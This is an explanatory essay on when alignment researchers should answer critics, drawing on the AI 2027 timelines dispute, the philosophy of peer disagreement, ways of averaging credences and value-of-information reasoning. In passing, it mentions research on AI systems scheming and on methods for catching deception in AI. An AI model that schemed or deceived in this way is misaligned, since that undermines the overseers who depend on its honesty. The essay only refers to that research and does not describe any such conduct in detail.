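# When Alignment Researchers Should Keep Engaging Critics, and When Debate Stops Paying

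## What is a researcher deciding when a critic objects?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. The field grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Most academics regarded it as a fringe interest until quite recently, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Much of the work now happens at AI companies and nonprofits. Many alignment researchers took it up because of AI risk, the danger that advanced AI does great harm. The worst case they have in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

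Many people think alignment researchers are wrong about the size of the danger or what to do about it, and some of them write long critiques. A researcher has to decide which critics to answer, because answering all of them would leave little time for other work, and answering none would leave uncorrected some mistakes that an outsider could have pointed out.

Suppose a researcher has published a forecast of when AI will be able to do her job. On Monday, she finds that a stranger has posted a long, technical critique of it. A proper answer would take the whole week, which she had set aside for an experiment.

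Something close to this happened to the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Their dates rested partly on a statistical model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. In June, a physicist writing as titotal published a long attack on that model. The forecasters first replied in a comment, then in full in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

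### Three decisions

The researcher has to decide whether to change her credence, whether to put more time into the argument, and whether to reply in public. People tend to treat these as a single decision, as if she had to do all three when the critique is good and none when it is bad.

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to a claim. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which is a credence above 0.1. Two people who both think extinction is unlikely can still disagree in their credences, if one says 0.1 and the other 0.001.

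The other two decisions are about what to do, and the researcher can't avoid making them by staying undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues all agree that surgery and medication are a close call for her patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but if she goes on investigating for days, she has in effect chosen not to operate. Similarly, the researcher can stay unsure about the critic's points for as long as she likes, but by the end of the week she will either have run the experiment or not.

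In the *AI 2027* case the answers came apart. The physicist had found a bug in the way the code estimated how much AI would speed up AI research, and fixing it moved the model's median date for the superhuman coder nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems. With everyone's corrections in, including a few small ones of the forecasters' own, the median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. (These are the outputs of one model with one forecaster's settings. The forecasters weigh other evidence too.)

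The forecasters and the critic disagreed most about the shape of the growth curve. After thinking it over, the forecasters concluded that they should have leaned further in the direction he objected to. They replied to him in public even though they rejected most of his points. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, recalled on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Johnson never wrote a big post about the model. The forecasters still made the corrections Johnson suggested.

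The researcher with the lost week has more choices than "engage" or "ignore". She could fix a bug in an hour, lower her credence, thank the critic in two lines and go back to her experiment. She could also find the critique unconvincing and still spend the week on a reply, because the officials who read her forecast are also reading the critique.

### What a critique contains

A long critique contains two kinds of evidence. The first is the arguments, which might identify a bug, a missing factor, or a step that does not follow. A reader can check a bug without knowing who the critic is. The second is the fact that the critic has looked at the matter and disagrees.

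A critic's disagreement can be evidence by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who remembers the family piano in the living room and learns that his sister remembers it in the den. She offers no argument, but she lived in the house too and her memory is about as good as his, so he now has a reason to doubt his own. Philosophers call her his epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and as reliable as he is on the question. Peers don't have to match on every count. A physicist may know more than an alignment researcher about testing models against data and less about AI, and the differences may cancel out.

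The researcher can easily count the same evidence twice. If she read the physicist's arguments, found them strong and lowered her credence, her new credence already reflects much of what she could learn from his disagreement. If she found them weak, she may still learn from his disagreement that a capable person weighs them differently.

Some points in a dispute also carry more weight than others. A crux is a claim or future event that would change a person's view of the main question if it were settled. The shape of the growth curve comes close to being one in the *AI 2027* dispute. The model extends a measurement of AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a set rate of success. If every doubling of the horizon takes as long as the last, growth is exponential. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling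 is a tenth easier than the one before. Treat that as a tenth less time, as they do for simplicity, and suppose the first doubling takes 5 months. Then the whole endless series of doublings fits into

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months,

after which the AI can finish a task of any length that people can.

The critic noticed that the present horizon does not appear in this sum. If the model starts from an AI that can manage 15 nanoseconds of human work instead of 15 minutes, it still reaches infinity on the same date. The forecasters replied that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a lower starting point should come with a slower first doubling, which restores the delay. This argument is a good example of one worth some hours, because it is precise, the answer to it changed how the forecasters explained the model, and future measurements will bear on which curve is right.

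It is hard to think of a measurement that would settle another part of the same critique. The physicist held that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual or empirical support. The forecasters held that the alternative is "vibes", and that vibes with a model beat vibes alone. In the AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland still accepted some of the physicist's points about the forecast itself but disagreed with basically all of his arguments about the value of such work.

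### What engagement returns and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of engaging critics is that errors get corrected. The forecasters paid the two critics $500 each, and their corrections accounted for most of a shift of more than two years in the model's median. Corrections don't always favour the sceptics. In their *Response*, the forecasters mention Tom Davidson's earlier model of AI progress, where fixing some badly wrong parameters seems to move the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

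Alignment researchers may need outside correction more than most researchers do. Transformer describes a small community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often share funders, offices and friends. It also quotes a group of researchers who see a standing risk of "groupthink" in studies of scheming by AI systems. They compare these studies with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. The comparison doesn't show that any particular result about scheming is wrong, but it suggests that outsiders are more likely than insiders to notice if one is.

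Persuading the critic is a less certain benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, recalls telling Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, that Sanders's estimate of the computation needed to run transformative AI was far off. Sanders had put it 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Kokotajlo calls the exchange productive and pleasant but does not mention whether Sanders changed the number.

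Onlookers may gain more from an exchange than either party. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now, pays off over a career, and is less worthwhile if AI will soon do the work. She will probably never post a comment, but reading a critique alongside its answer can help her decide, even if the two sides never agree.

People can also cooperate on policy without settling what divides them. The physicist advised plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI. The forecasters advise the same, and add that such plans must cover the case where AI arrives soon. The two sides could agree on many practical measures, though they would disagree about how much to spend preparing for that case.

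A researcher has to weigh all this against the time it takes to reply. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, the head administrator of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, guesses that an acceptable answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long as the comment took to write. At that rate, a researcher would need a working week to answer one day of a critic's work. The guess comes from a post defending the ban of one persistent commenter after years of conflict. It also concerns comments, which can be as short as a one-line request for a definition. The ratio must be much lower when a critic has spent serious time rebuilding somebody's model from the code.

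The administrator's account of fatigue is more convincing than the number because the mechanism is easy to recognise. The critic can leave the thread at any time without being blamed, but the author feels bound to stay. She keeps explaining herself to a critic who isn't satisfied, until she gives up and probably does not post again, so readers would lose her next piece. In the same post, though, the administrator concedes that the imbalance is no problem in itself where people trust each other, and that hard criticism is part of what makes the forum worth reading.

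Safety researchers are short of time even before a critic objects. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. One is "We are all too busy with other things and nobody wants to." A week matters a lot to people who think they have only a few years to make AI safe.

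A public reply can also bring a weak claim an audience it would not have found alone, and some dissenters count on this. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that dissent, though usually good for science, can hold it back. One of their examples is the research that tobacco companies funded to cast doubt on whether smoking causes lung cancer. In climate science, they argue, scientists have had to answer seemingly endless unhelpful objections and have grown afraid to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allows. The physicist's critique of *AI 2027* was not this kind of dissent, but a researcher does not always know which kind she is dealing with when she decides whether to reply.

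### The critics in late 2026

By September 2026 the argument had spread well beyond specialist forums. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and went on television. Opinion about AI risk was shifting. Critics with very different complaints responded to him and his former employers.

Some critics think extinction by AI is a fantasy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), holds that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse. Ball objects to the framing more than the probabilities, and sees the extinction story as one the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable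 stories of doom* (2025) that no evidence could count against the predictions, and they complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to", which makes engagement difficult for critics too.

Others expect AI to change society a great deal, but slowly, as electricity did. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a capable system is quicker than adapting firms, laws and habits to it. They expect that adaptation to take decades, which would leave time to find and fix problems.

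Critics who put present harms first want attention and money to go where AI is hurting people today or is most likely to hurt them soon. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. He grants that all future human life is an enormous exposure, but argues that far more mundane losses are far more likely and that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. Many alignment researchers would accept the formula and answer that an enormous exposure makes even a small chance matter, so the disagreement is about how small the chance is and whether anyone can estimate it.

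People who call safety-minded laboratories reckless often take the danger entirely seriously. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states their case in its title. The magazine also objects to private companies having so much power over the human future, whether or not extinction is a risk. Coxon made the charge of recklessness as an insider, and in November 2026 the signers of a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". An alignment researcher at Anthropic could agree exactly with Coxon about the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to work there. Further argument about probabilities would not resolve that disagreement.

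## Should the mere fact that a capable critic disagrees change your mind?

Suppose the researcher reads the whole critique of her forecast, fixes the bug, and finds the rest of the critique unpersuasive. Should she change her credence just because a capable person studied the same question and came to a different answer?

Conciliationists think a researcher should revise her view when a critic disagrees, at least if the critic is her epistemic peer. Defenders of steadfastness think she may sometimes keep the same credence. Most of this debate dates from the last twenty years or so, and much of it discusses an example in which two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers.

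### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that you and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to a bill and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one of your friends does the same and gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

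Your friend has given you higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well you have reasoned. She has added nothing about the bill itself, which you can both see. Christensen compares this to the case of a doctor who has just worked out a dose when she learns that she earlier took a drug that makes 99% of people botch such calculations. She may be in the other 1%, but she can't tell from her own reasoning, so she has to get the dose checked.

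*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) describes two copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same articles. In 80% of cases they agree and are right, and in 10% they agree and are wrong. In the remaining 10% they disagree, and each is right half the time. Before you hear your colleague's count, you should be 85% confident in your own (the 80% plus half of the last 10%). If her count differs, you know you are in the last group, so your confidence should fall to 50%. The 85% already includes the chance that she disagrees, so only her actual disagreement should lower your confidence.

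According to Christensen, you can't conclude that your friend slipped just because you worked out the share to be $43. When you ask which of you made the mistake, you have to set aside the reasoning that led you to $43, because that reasoning is what you are checking. Philosophers call this the independence principle. You can still use other facts about your friend, for instance that she has had more wine than you.

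You can also dismiss some answers out of hand. If your friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, you don't have to change your mind much. Christensen thinks you can discount her answer without relying on your own, because you have compared her figure with the total, a check that goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't. If you had come up with $450 yourself, you would have rejected it too. Similarly, if a critic's argument implies that AI systems can't do something they did last month, an alignment researcher can discount it without relying on her own forecast.

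In 2007, the philosopher Adam Elga defended a strict version of conciliationism that he called the equal weight view. If you counted someone as your equal on a question before either of you had thought it through, then when you disagree, you should think yourself no more likely to be right than she is. Justin retells Elga's main argument using the copy-editors. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed. After a long run of disagreements, you would be very sure that you were the better editor, even though nobody had checked your counts. It is absurd to conclude this only because your colleague kept disagreeing with you. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake about their critics. If they treat each sceptic's dissent as evidence of poor judgement, they will end up certain that sceptics have poor judgement before any forecast has come due.

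### The case for holding firm

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher who has written several papers against the equal weight view, at first argued that someone who has read the evidence correctly need not change their mind. If the numbers on the bill support $43 and you added them correctly, your friend's mistake doesn't change that. Christensen replies with a case in which seventeen diners, all expert mental calculators, agree on $45. Kelly's argument would let you ignore all of them, which Christensen thinks would be grossly irrational even if the answer really is $43.

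Kelly (2010) took a more moderate position, the total evidence view. He accepts that when two equally good observers see different horses win a race, both should suspend judgement. But when people reason from shared evidence, he thinks that evidence still counts alongside their opinions of it. Suppose the published evidence on some question about AI supports a credence of 0.2. One peer has read it correctly and is at 0.2, while the other has misread it and is at 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly would have the first peer move less than the second. He also objects that the equal weight view makes it too easy to be rational. If both peers misread the evidence and arrive at 0.8, neither has to move on that view, and it would be odd if their agreement were enough to make 0.8 reasonable.

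Kelly seems right about which of the two peers is doing better. This is harder to turn into advice, because each peer believes she is the one who read the evidence correctly.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen admits that people at least as able as he is reject his political and philosophical views, but he is inclined to think that he has "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. Christensen answers this well by imagining two people with a rare gift for seeing at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are nearly always right. One day, it seems obvious to one of them that a number is prime and obvious to the other that it isn't. Both have the feeling of insight, so neither can use it to work out who is right. Anyone who finds it obvious that AI will kill everyone, or that it won't, is in the same position.

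Jennifer Lackey puts more weight on how well justified your belief was to begin with. As Justin describes her view, you weigh that justification against your confidence that the other person is your peer. If a normally sensible colleague told you that the Black Death never happened, you would sooner conclude that something was wrong with him than with the history books. Justin agrees about the Black Death but doesn't think confidence explains it. He describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot points out that they may be short of oxygen at their altitude, and that pilots in that state feel clear-headed but get such calculations right only half the time. Being very sure about the fuel would not answer his concern.

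Justin handles the Black Death case by narrowing the independence principle, so that you set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt. If two colleagues are equals on common historical knowledge, one of them can still rely on a magazine article that only she has read. Justin admits that this leaves a problem if both colleagues have read the article.

Even if Lackey is right, her argument gives little reason to hold firm when a capable critic disagrees about AI risk, because hardly anyone's credence in an AI catastrophe is as well supported as belief in the Black Death.

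Some people would rather say that both sides are reasonable. Christensen tests this idea with two doctors. You are 65% confident in diagnosis A, which is simpler. Your colleague is 65% confident in diagnosis B, which fits the data a little better. The treatment for A is excruciating. If you really think her opinion is as well supported as yours, it's hard to see how you could put the patient through that treatment on the strength of your own. An alignment researcher who calls for costly restrictions on AI faces the same difficulty. She can't comfortably tell people that a critic's 0.1% is just as reasonable as her 20% and then ask them to act on the 20%. (She could argue that 0.1% is already high enough to justify the restrictions, but then she doesn't need the 20%.)

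### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

Well-informed philosophers disagree about conciliationism. A conciliationist should therefore lose confidence in it, which looks like a serious problem for the view. Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that almost any defence will face the same problem, because peers will dispute its premises too.

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, accepted the objection to any view on which you should conciliate about everything. His example is a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster and also recommends trusting a rival magazine, which recommends a different toaster. Nobody who wants just one toaster can follow all of that advice. To be consistent, a magazine has to rank itself first among magazines, and Elga thinks a rule for handling disagreement has to make a similar exception for itself, so that you give ground on many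 questions but not on how to respond to disagreement. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that neither Elga nor a later defender of the exception has given a good reason for it.

The exception may not be necessary. Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, points out that you can suspend judgement about a rule and still do what it requires, just as people often comply with rules without thinking about them.

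Justin replies to Dixon that the damage to conciliationism depends on how opinions are distributed. Suppose eight philosophers give conciliationism a credence of 0.8 and a ninth gives it 0.1. If they all move to the average, they end up at 0.72, which is still fairly confident. Justin shows only that philosophers' opinions could be distributed this way. Christensen told the magazine 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in conciliationism than conciliationism allows.

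The objection should trouble a philosopher more than a researcher with a critic, because the researcher can give the rule some weight without being certain of it. If she can't decide between staying at 20% and moving to 10%, she could reasonably settle on something like 15%, so the critic would still have changed her estimate.

### Splitting the difference between 20% and 0.12%

In a study that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. Suppose one person from each group regard each other as peers and agree to meet in the middle.

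The obvious way is to take the arithmetic mean:

(0.20 + 0.0012) / 2 = 0.1006, or about 10%.

They could also average the log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the two people start with

0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 and 0.0012 / 0.9988 = 0.0012014.

The natural logarithms of these odds are −1.386 and −6.724, and their mean is −4.055. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.01733. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves:

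0.01733 / 1.01733 = 0.0170, or about 1.7%.

Both methods treat the two people equally, but in different senses. With the arithmetic mean, both move by the same number of percentage points, so the worried person halves her estimate while the sceptic multiplies his by 84. With log-odds, both change their odds by a factor of about 14.

If you think it's a coin toss which of you has the right number, the number you should expect is the arithmetic mean. But when new evidence comes in, the arithmetic mean gives different results depending on whether you average before or after updating. Suppose both people learn of an experimental result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. They end up at 21.6% if they update first and then average, but at 25.1% if they average first and then update. Averaging log-odds gives 4.9% in either order. In *Disagreement, Equal Weight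 and Commutativity*, Wilson finds a similar fault in Elga's own framework, where it matters whether you conciliate before or after taking in other evidence.

Averaging log-odds has a drawback too, because it gives a lot of weight to anyone who is extremely sure. If the sceptic had said one in a million, the log-odds average would have fallen to 0.05%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 10%.

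If the two people are peers on only some questions, simple averaging can also produce incoherent credences, as Jehle and Fitelson showed in *What is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009). Suppose the worried researcher gives 0.2 to powerful AI arriving by 2040 and going badly, 0.4 to its arriving by then and going well, and 0.1 and 0.3 to bad and good outcomes without it. The sceptic gives 0.1 to each of the first two. The researcher regards him as a peer on only those two, so she averages their numbers and gets 0.15 and 0.25. Her four probabilities now add up to 0.8 instead of 1. To fix this, she has to change at least one of them, perhaps one on which she had no reason to listen to him. Jehle and Fitelson suggest making the smallest changes that restore coherence.

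So a researcher at 20% who agrees to split the difference still hasn't settled how far to move. She might have to halve her estimate or divide it by twelve.

### Who is a peer on AI risk?

Both calculations assume that the two people deserve equal weight. If your friend were even slightly more reliable than you, Christensen would say you should move more than halfway toward your friend's view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what puts a person in a good position to answer a question, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias. On AI risk, different groups have different advantages. Machine learning experts know how the systems work, but some have spent little time on the arguments about catastrophe. Alignment researchers have spent years on those arguments, but many took up the work because they already thought AI was dangerous, so it's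 not surprising that they agree about that.

Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts on resolved questions. Such a record is hard to fake, but nobody has built one by forecasting existential catastrophes. Philosophers can often tell when a conclusion doesn't follow, but that skill is of limited help in predicting how fast AI will improve. A critic from either group could be the researcher's peer.

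The restaurant case is easy because you know how often your friend has been right. *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) extends this to science by counting two scientists as peers if they have similar rates of success and failure in their field. They can be peers even if they work very differently, as two leading primatology institutes in Germany and Japan do. We can't use this test for predictions about whether a new technology will end civilisation, because nobody has a track record of getting them right or wrong.

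Cocchiaro and Trpin argue that people may have reason to conciliate even if nobody has any peers on this question. If two people are not equally well placed to judge it, one of them is better placed, and the other has even more reason to give way than a peer would. A researcher who can't tell which of the two she is shouldn't assume that she is the better placed one.

She could instead look at critics' track records on related questions. Forecasts about AI capabilities can be checked every few months, and a critic who has done well on them deserves some weight on how fast AI will improve. Nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to predicting catastrophe. She has no track record on that question either, so even if no critic had written to her, she would have little reason to be sure of 20% rather than 5% or 40%.

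The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of peer. You may think that Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether the planet is warming. But you would be 95% sure she was wrong if you learned that she denied it. Taylor is then your "likelihood peer" but not your "conditional peer". Two maths students who know that each has been right in 40% of their past disagreements are peers in both senses.

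Many alignment researchers probably see a respected sceptic in machine learning as they would see Taylor, and would trust her judgement until she disagreed with them. In the climate case, you can defend this without going over the science yourself by pointing to an overwhelming expert consensus. AI risk has no such consensus, so researchers would usually have to rely on their own arguments, which the independence principle forbids.

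Elga's view would give an alignment researcher less reason to change her mind. He thinks political opponents rarely count each other as peers. Even if you set aside your reasoning about abortion itself, you still judge your opponent by her views on souls, rights and the treatment of the dying, and you think she is wrong about most of those. Disagreements about AI risk are similarly tied to questions about whether AI systems will have goals of their own and whether there will be warning signs. Elga's answer saves conciliationists from having to be agnostic about everything controversial, but it also leads people to give most weight to those who already agree with them, which is a real drawback in a community as small and close-knit as alignment research.

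A fairer test is whether, before you knew the critic's conclusion, you would have been glad to have him check your work. If so, you should give his disagreement some weight. The same goes for a group of critics, except that ten people who took their view from the same source should not count as ten independent critics. The test fails in what philosophers call deep disagreements, where the two sides don't agree on what good reasoning looks like.

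### Believing a theory and pursuing it

Scientists often keep their views when their peers disagree, and philosophers of science often praise them for it. Cocchiaro and Trpin call this the puzzle of scientific disagreement. Their main example comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Johan Giesecke, who advised the Swedish public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led the COVID-19 team at Imperial College London, disagreed about what share of infected people would die and how much strict measures would change the long-run number of deaths. They had seen much the same data and had similar standing. By the reasoning of the restaurant case, each should have moved towards the other's view, but neither did.

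Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that both men may well have been rational. A scientist who holds out can keep alive a line of research that everyone else would have dropped. In computer models of scientific communities, some stubbornness helps keep the group from settling too early on a wrong theory. Cocchiaro and Trpin think this matters most when new evidence is coming. If two researchers have used the same method on the same evidence and reached different results, they should usually each move toward the other's view.

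Believing a theory, or having a high credence in it, is different from pursuing it, which means spending time developing and testing it. Suppose exactly one of two methods for controlling an AI system will work, and there is a 60% chance that it's the first. If ten teams all work on the first method, there is a 40% chance that all ten are wasting their time. It would be better for some of them to work on the second, which they can do without believing in it.

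Cocchiaro and Trpin draw a less sharp line, treating steadfastness as a norm that can sometimes outweigh the pressure to conciliate. But most of the benefits they describe come from people working on different things, which people can still do after changing their credences. The practical worry is motivation, since few people will spend ten years on an idea they think will probably fail.

On AI risk, the distinction makes conciliating somewhat easier to accept. A researcher who lowers her estimate of the chance of human extinction from 20% to 2% can carry on with her experiments, because a 2% risk is still well worth reducing. But when officials ask her how likely a catastrophe is, she should give them her credence after taking the critics' disagreement into account. Cocchiaro and Trpin also warn scientists to think about the consequences of refusing to conciliate when governments are listening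 to them. They cite research which found that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll of the pandemic in Sweden.

### What each view implies for further debate

If the equal weight view is right, the researcher can quickly account for the mere fact that the critic disagrees, without further debate. She needs his credence, some idea of how reliable he is, and a rule for combining his credence with hers. She may still want to keep arguing, because he might find another bug, but she can settle on a credence without persuading him or fully understanding his view.

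Staying at 20% takes more work, because she needs some reason to think she has read the evidence better than he has. It needs to be something like the check that ruled out $450, which he could examine and try to fault, and not just her own conviction, since he has that too. She can only find out whether she has such a reason by showing it to people who want to prove her wrong.

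## What is one more round of argument worth?

A researcher who is willing to explain her reasons to critics may still wonder how long to continue. Another round might reveal a mistake, but it will also take hours from her other work. To compare the two, she can estimate the value of information, which is how much better she expects her decisions to be if she learns something before choosing.

### Two projects

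Suppose an alignment researcher has to choose between two projects. Project X produces 100 units of whatever she values if a hypothesis H is true, and nothing if it is false. H might be the claim that a method for catching deception in today's AI systems will also work on more capable ones. Project Y produces 50 units either way. She thinks H is 80% likely, so she expects 80 units from X and 50 from Y, and she plans to choose X.

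A critic now asks her for an hour. She thinks there is a 10% chance that he will produce an argument that lowers her credence to 0.3. X would then be worth only 30 to her, so she would switch to Y and be 20 units better off. Otherwise she will stay with X. Hearing the critic is therefore worth

0.10 × (50 − 30) = 2 units.

If he fails to produce the argument, she should become slightly more confident, because a capable person has looked for a serious objection and not found one. Her credence should rise to about 0.856. That is the figure at which her possible future credences average out to her present one:

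0.10 × 0.3 + 0.90 × 0.856 = 0.80.

If they averaged less than 0.8, she would be expecting the critic to lower her credence, and she should lower it before he starts. The rise to 0.856 adds nothing to the value of the hour, because she would have chosen X anyway.

The argument might also mislead her. At a credence of 0.3, H still has a 30% chance of being true. So there is a 3% chance that she loses 50 units by listening to the critic and abandoning a project that would have worked, and a 7% chance that she gains 50 by listening. Her expected net gain is again 2 units.

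If Y were worth only 20, hearing the critic would be worth nothing for this decision. His argument could still lower her probability for H from 0.8 to 0.3, but X would then be worth 30, so she would continue with it. However, she may have other decisions that depend on H, such as what to tell officials who ask about it, and she should count those too.

In general, if A₁, A₂ and so on are her options and E₁, E₂ and so on are the things she might learn,

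value of information = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) − maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ).

EU is expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability. The first term is her EU if she learns which E is true and then picks the best option. The second is her EU if she picks now. With the critic, these are 82 and 80.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative for an ideal reasoner who can get the evidence without spending money, time or effort. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

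The proof works because someone who looks first can choose a different option for each result, instead of one option for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing income tax rates. If it can pick the best scheme for each state, total income will be at least as high as under any single national scheme, because it could still pick the same scheme everywhere. Looking is strictly better unless some option is best whatever the result.

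Good assumed that looking at more evidence uses up no resources. Ahmed and Salow stress that these include time and other opportunities as well as money, so his theorem doesn't tell anyone to read everything on a subject before writing a paper about it. A researcher who hears out every critic because "more evidence can't hurt" has overlooked this assumption.

He also assumed that the person who looks will respond to the evidence correctly. An ideal reasoner can cope with misleading arguments, since she allows for how often such arguments mislead. Real people may not. Imagine a critic so eloquent that he has a 10% chance of talking the researcher down to 0.3 whether or not H is true. His success tells her nothing about H, so she should stay at 0.8. If she takes him at face value and switches to Y, she gives up 80 for 50, and hearing him is worth

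0.10 × (50 − 80) = −3 units.

If a researcher is so obstinate that no argument would make her switch, the hour is worth nothing to her, however good the critic is. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing in 1989 that wishful thinking, obstinacy, forgetfulness and failures of imagination can each make the theorem fail.

More information can leave even careful people worse off. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a free plot summary of the novel, but the summary would spoil the book. Similarly, a researcher might need some optimism to finish a project, and dwelling on objections could make the project less likely to succeed.

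Ahmed and Salow's example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. From a glance, you can tell its position only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so you would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on an even number, and you would lose. The same thing happens at every position, so you can know in advance that a free look will lead you to a losing bet. The example is contentious because it assumes you can't tell exactly what evidence you have received.

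A more practical problem is that many people don't have a precise credence about AI risk. If a researcher's credence is "somewhere between 5% and 40%", Good's proof doesn't apply to her as it stands. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that under the plausible existing rules for making decisions with imprecise credences, free evidence is not always worth having.

### When to stop

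Time is usually the main cost of an argument. The researcher should go on to another round if

chance that it changes her choice × gain from changing > cost of the round.

With projects X and Y, the gain is 20 units. If an hour with the critic takes 1 unit away from her other work, she should continue only while he has more than a 5% chance of producing the argument in that hour. If unproductive rounds have cut the chance to 2%, the expected gain from another hour is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units, and she should stop.

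The chance falls because each unproductive round is some evidence that the critic doesn't have the argument. Suppose she starts out 20% sure that he has it, and thinks that if he does, he has an even chance of getting it across in any one round. That gives the 10% she began with. Updating by Bayes' rule after each failure gives:

| Unproductive rounds so far | Chance that the next round succeeds | Value of the next round |
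|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3 |

If each round takes 1 unit, she should hear two rounds and decline the third. In a real debate, the chance could fall faster or slower. Researchers have counted how many exchanges it takes to change someone's mind online. A new critic with different objections starts again at the top of the table.

Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but the rule is still useful when the answer isn't close. If she is choosing a research programme for the next five years, the payoffs might be a hundred times larger, and even a 2% chance of changing her mind would be worth 40 units. If she has already signed the contract for project X and can't get out of it, no argument about H will improve that choice.

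She can also apply the rule too narrowly, by judging an argument one step at a time. Some arguments have two steps, neither of which would move her on its own. If she judges the first step alone, she will skip it and never reach the second. She should compare the value of the whole argument with the time it takes to hear both steps. She should also be wary of assuming there is no chance the critic will move her just because she can't imagine what he might say, since a good critic is useful partly because he thinks of things she wouldn't.

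The inequality leaves out what onlookers learn from the exchange. The exchange can be worth continuing for their sake even when it no longer benefits her.

### How ideal debaters would argue

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people must have equal credences, even if they have seen quite different evidence, when two conditions hold. They must have the same prior, meaning that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. Their present credences must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

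He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people think every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. The other gets tails, so his probability is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Reaching agreement is harder if neither person knows how many tosses the other made. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail is also at 2/3, so the other person can no longer infer the evidence from the number. They may have to announce revised numbers and revise again. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that this exchange always ends in agreement if each person's information can take only finitely many forms.

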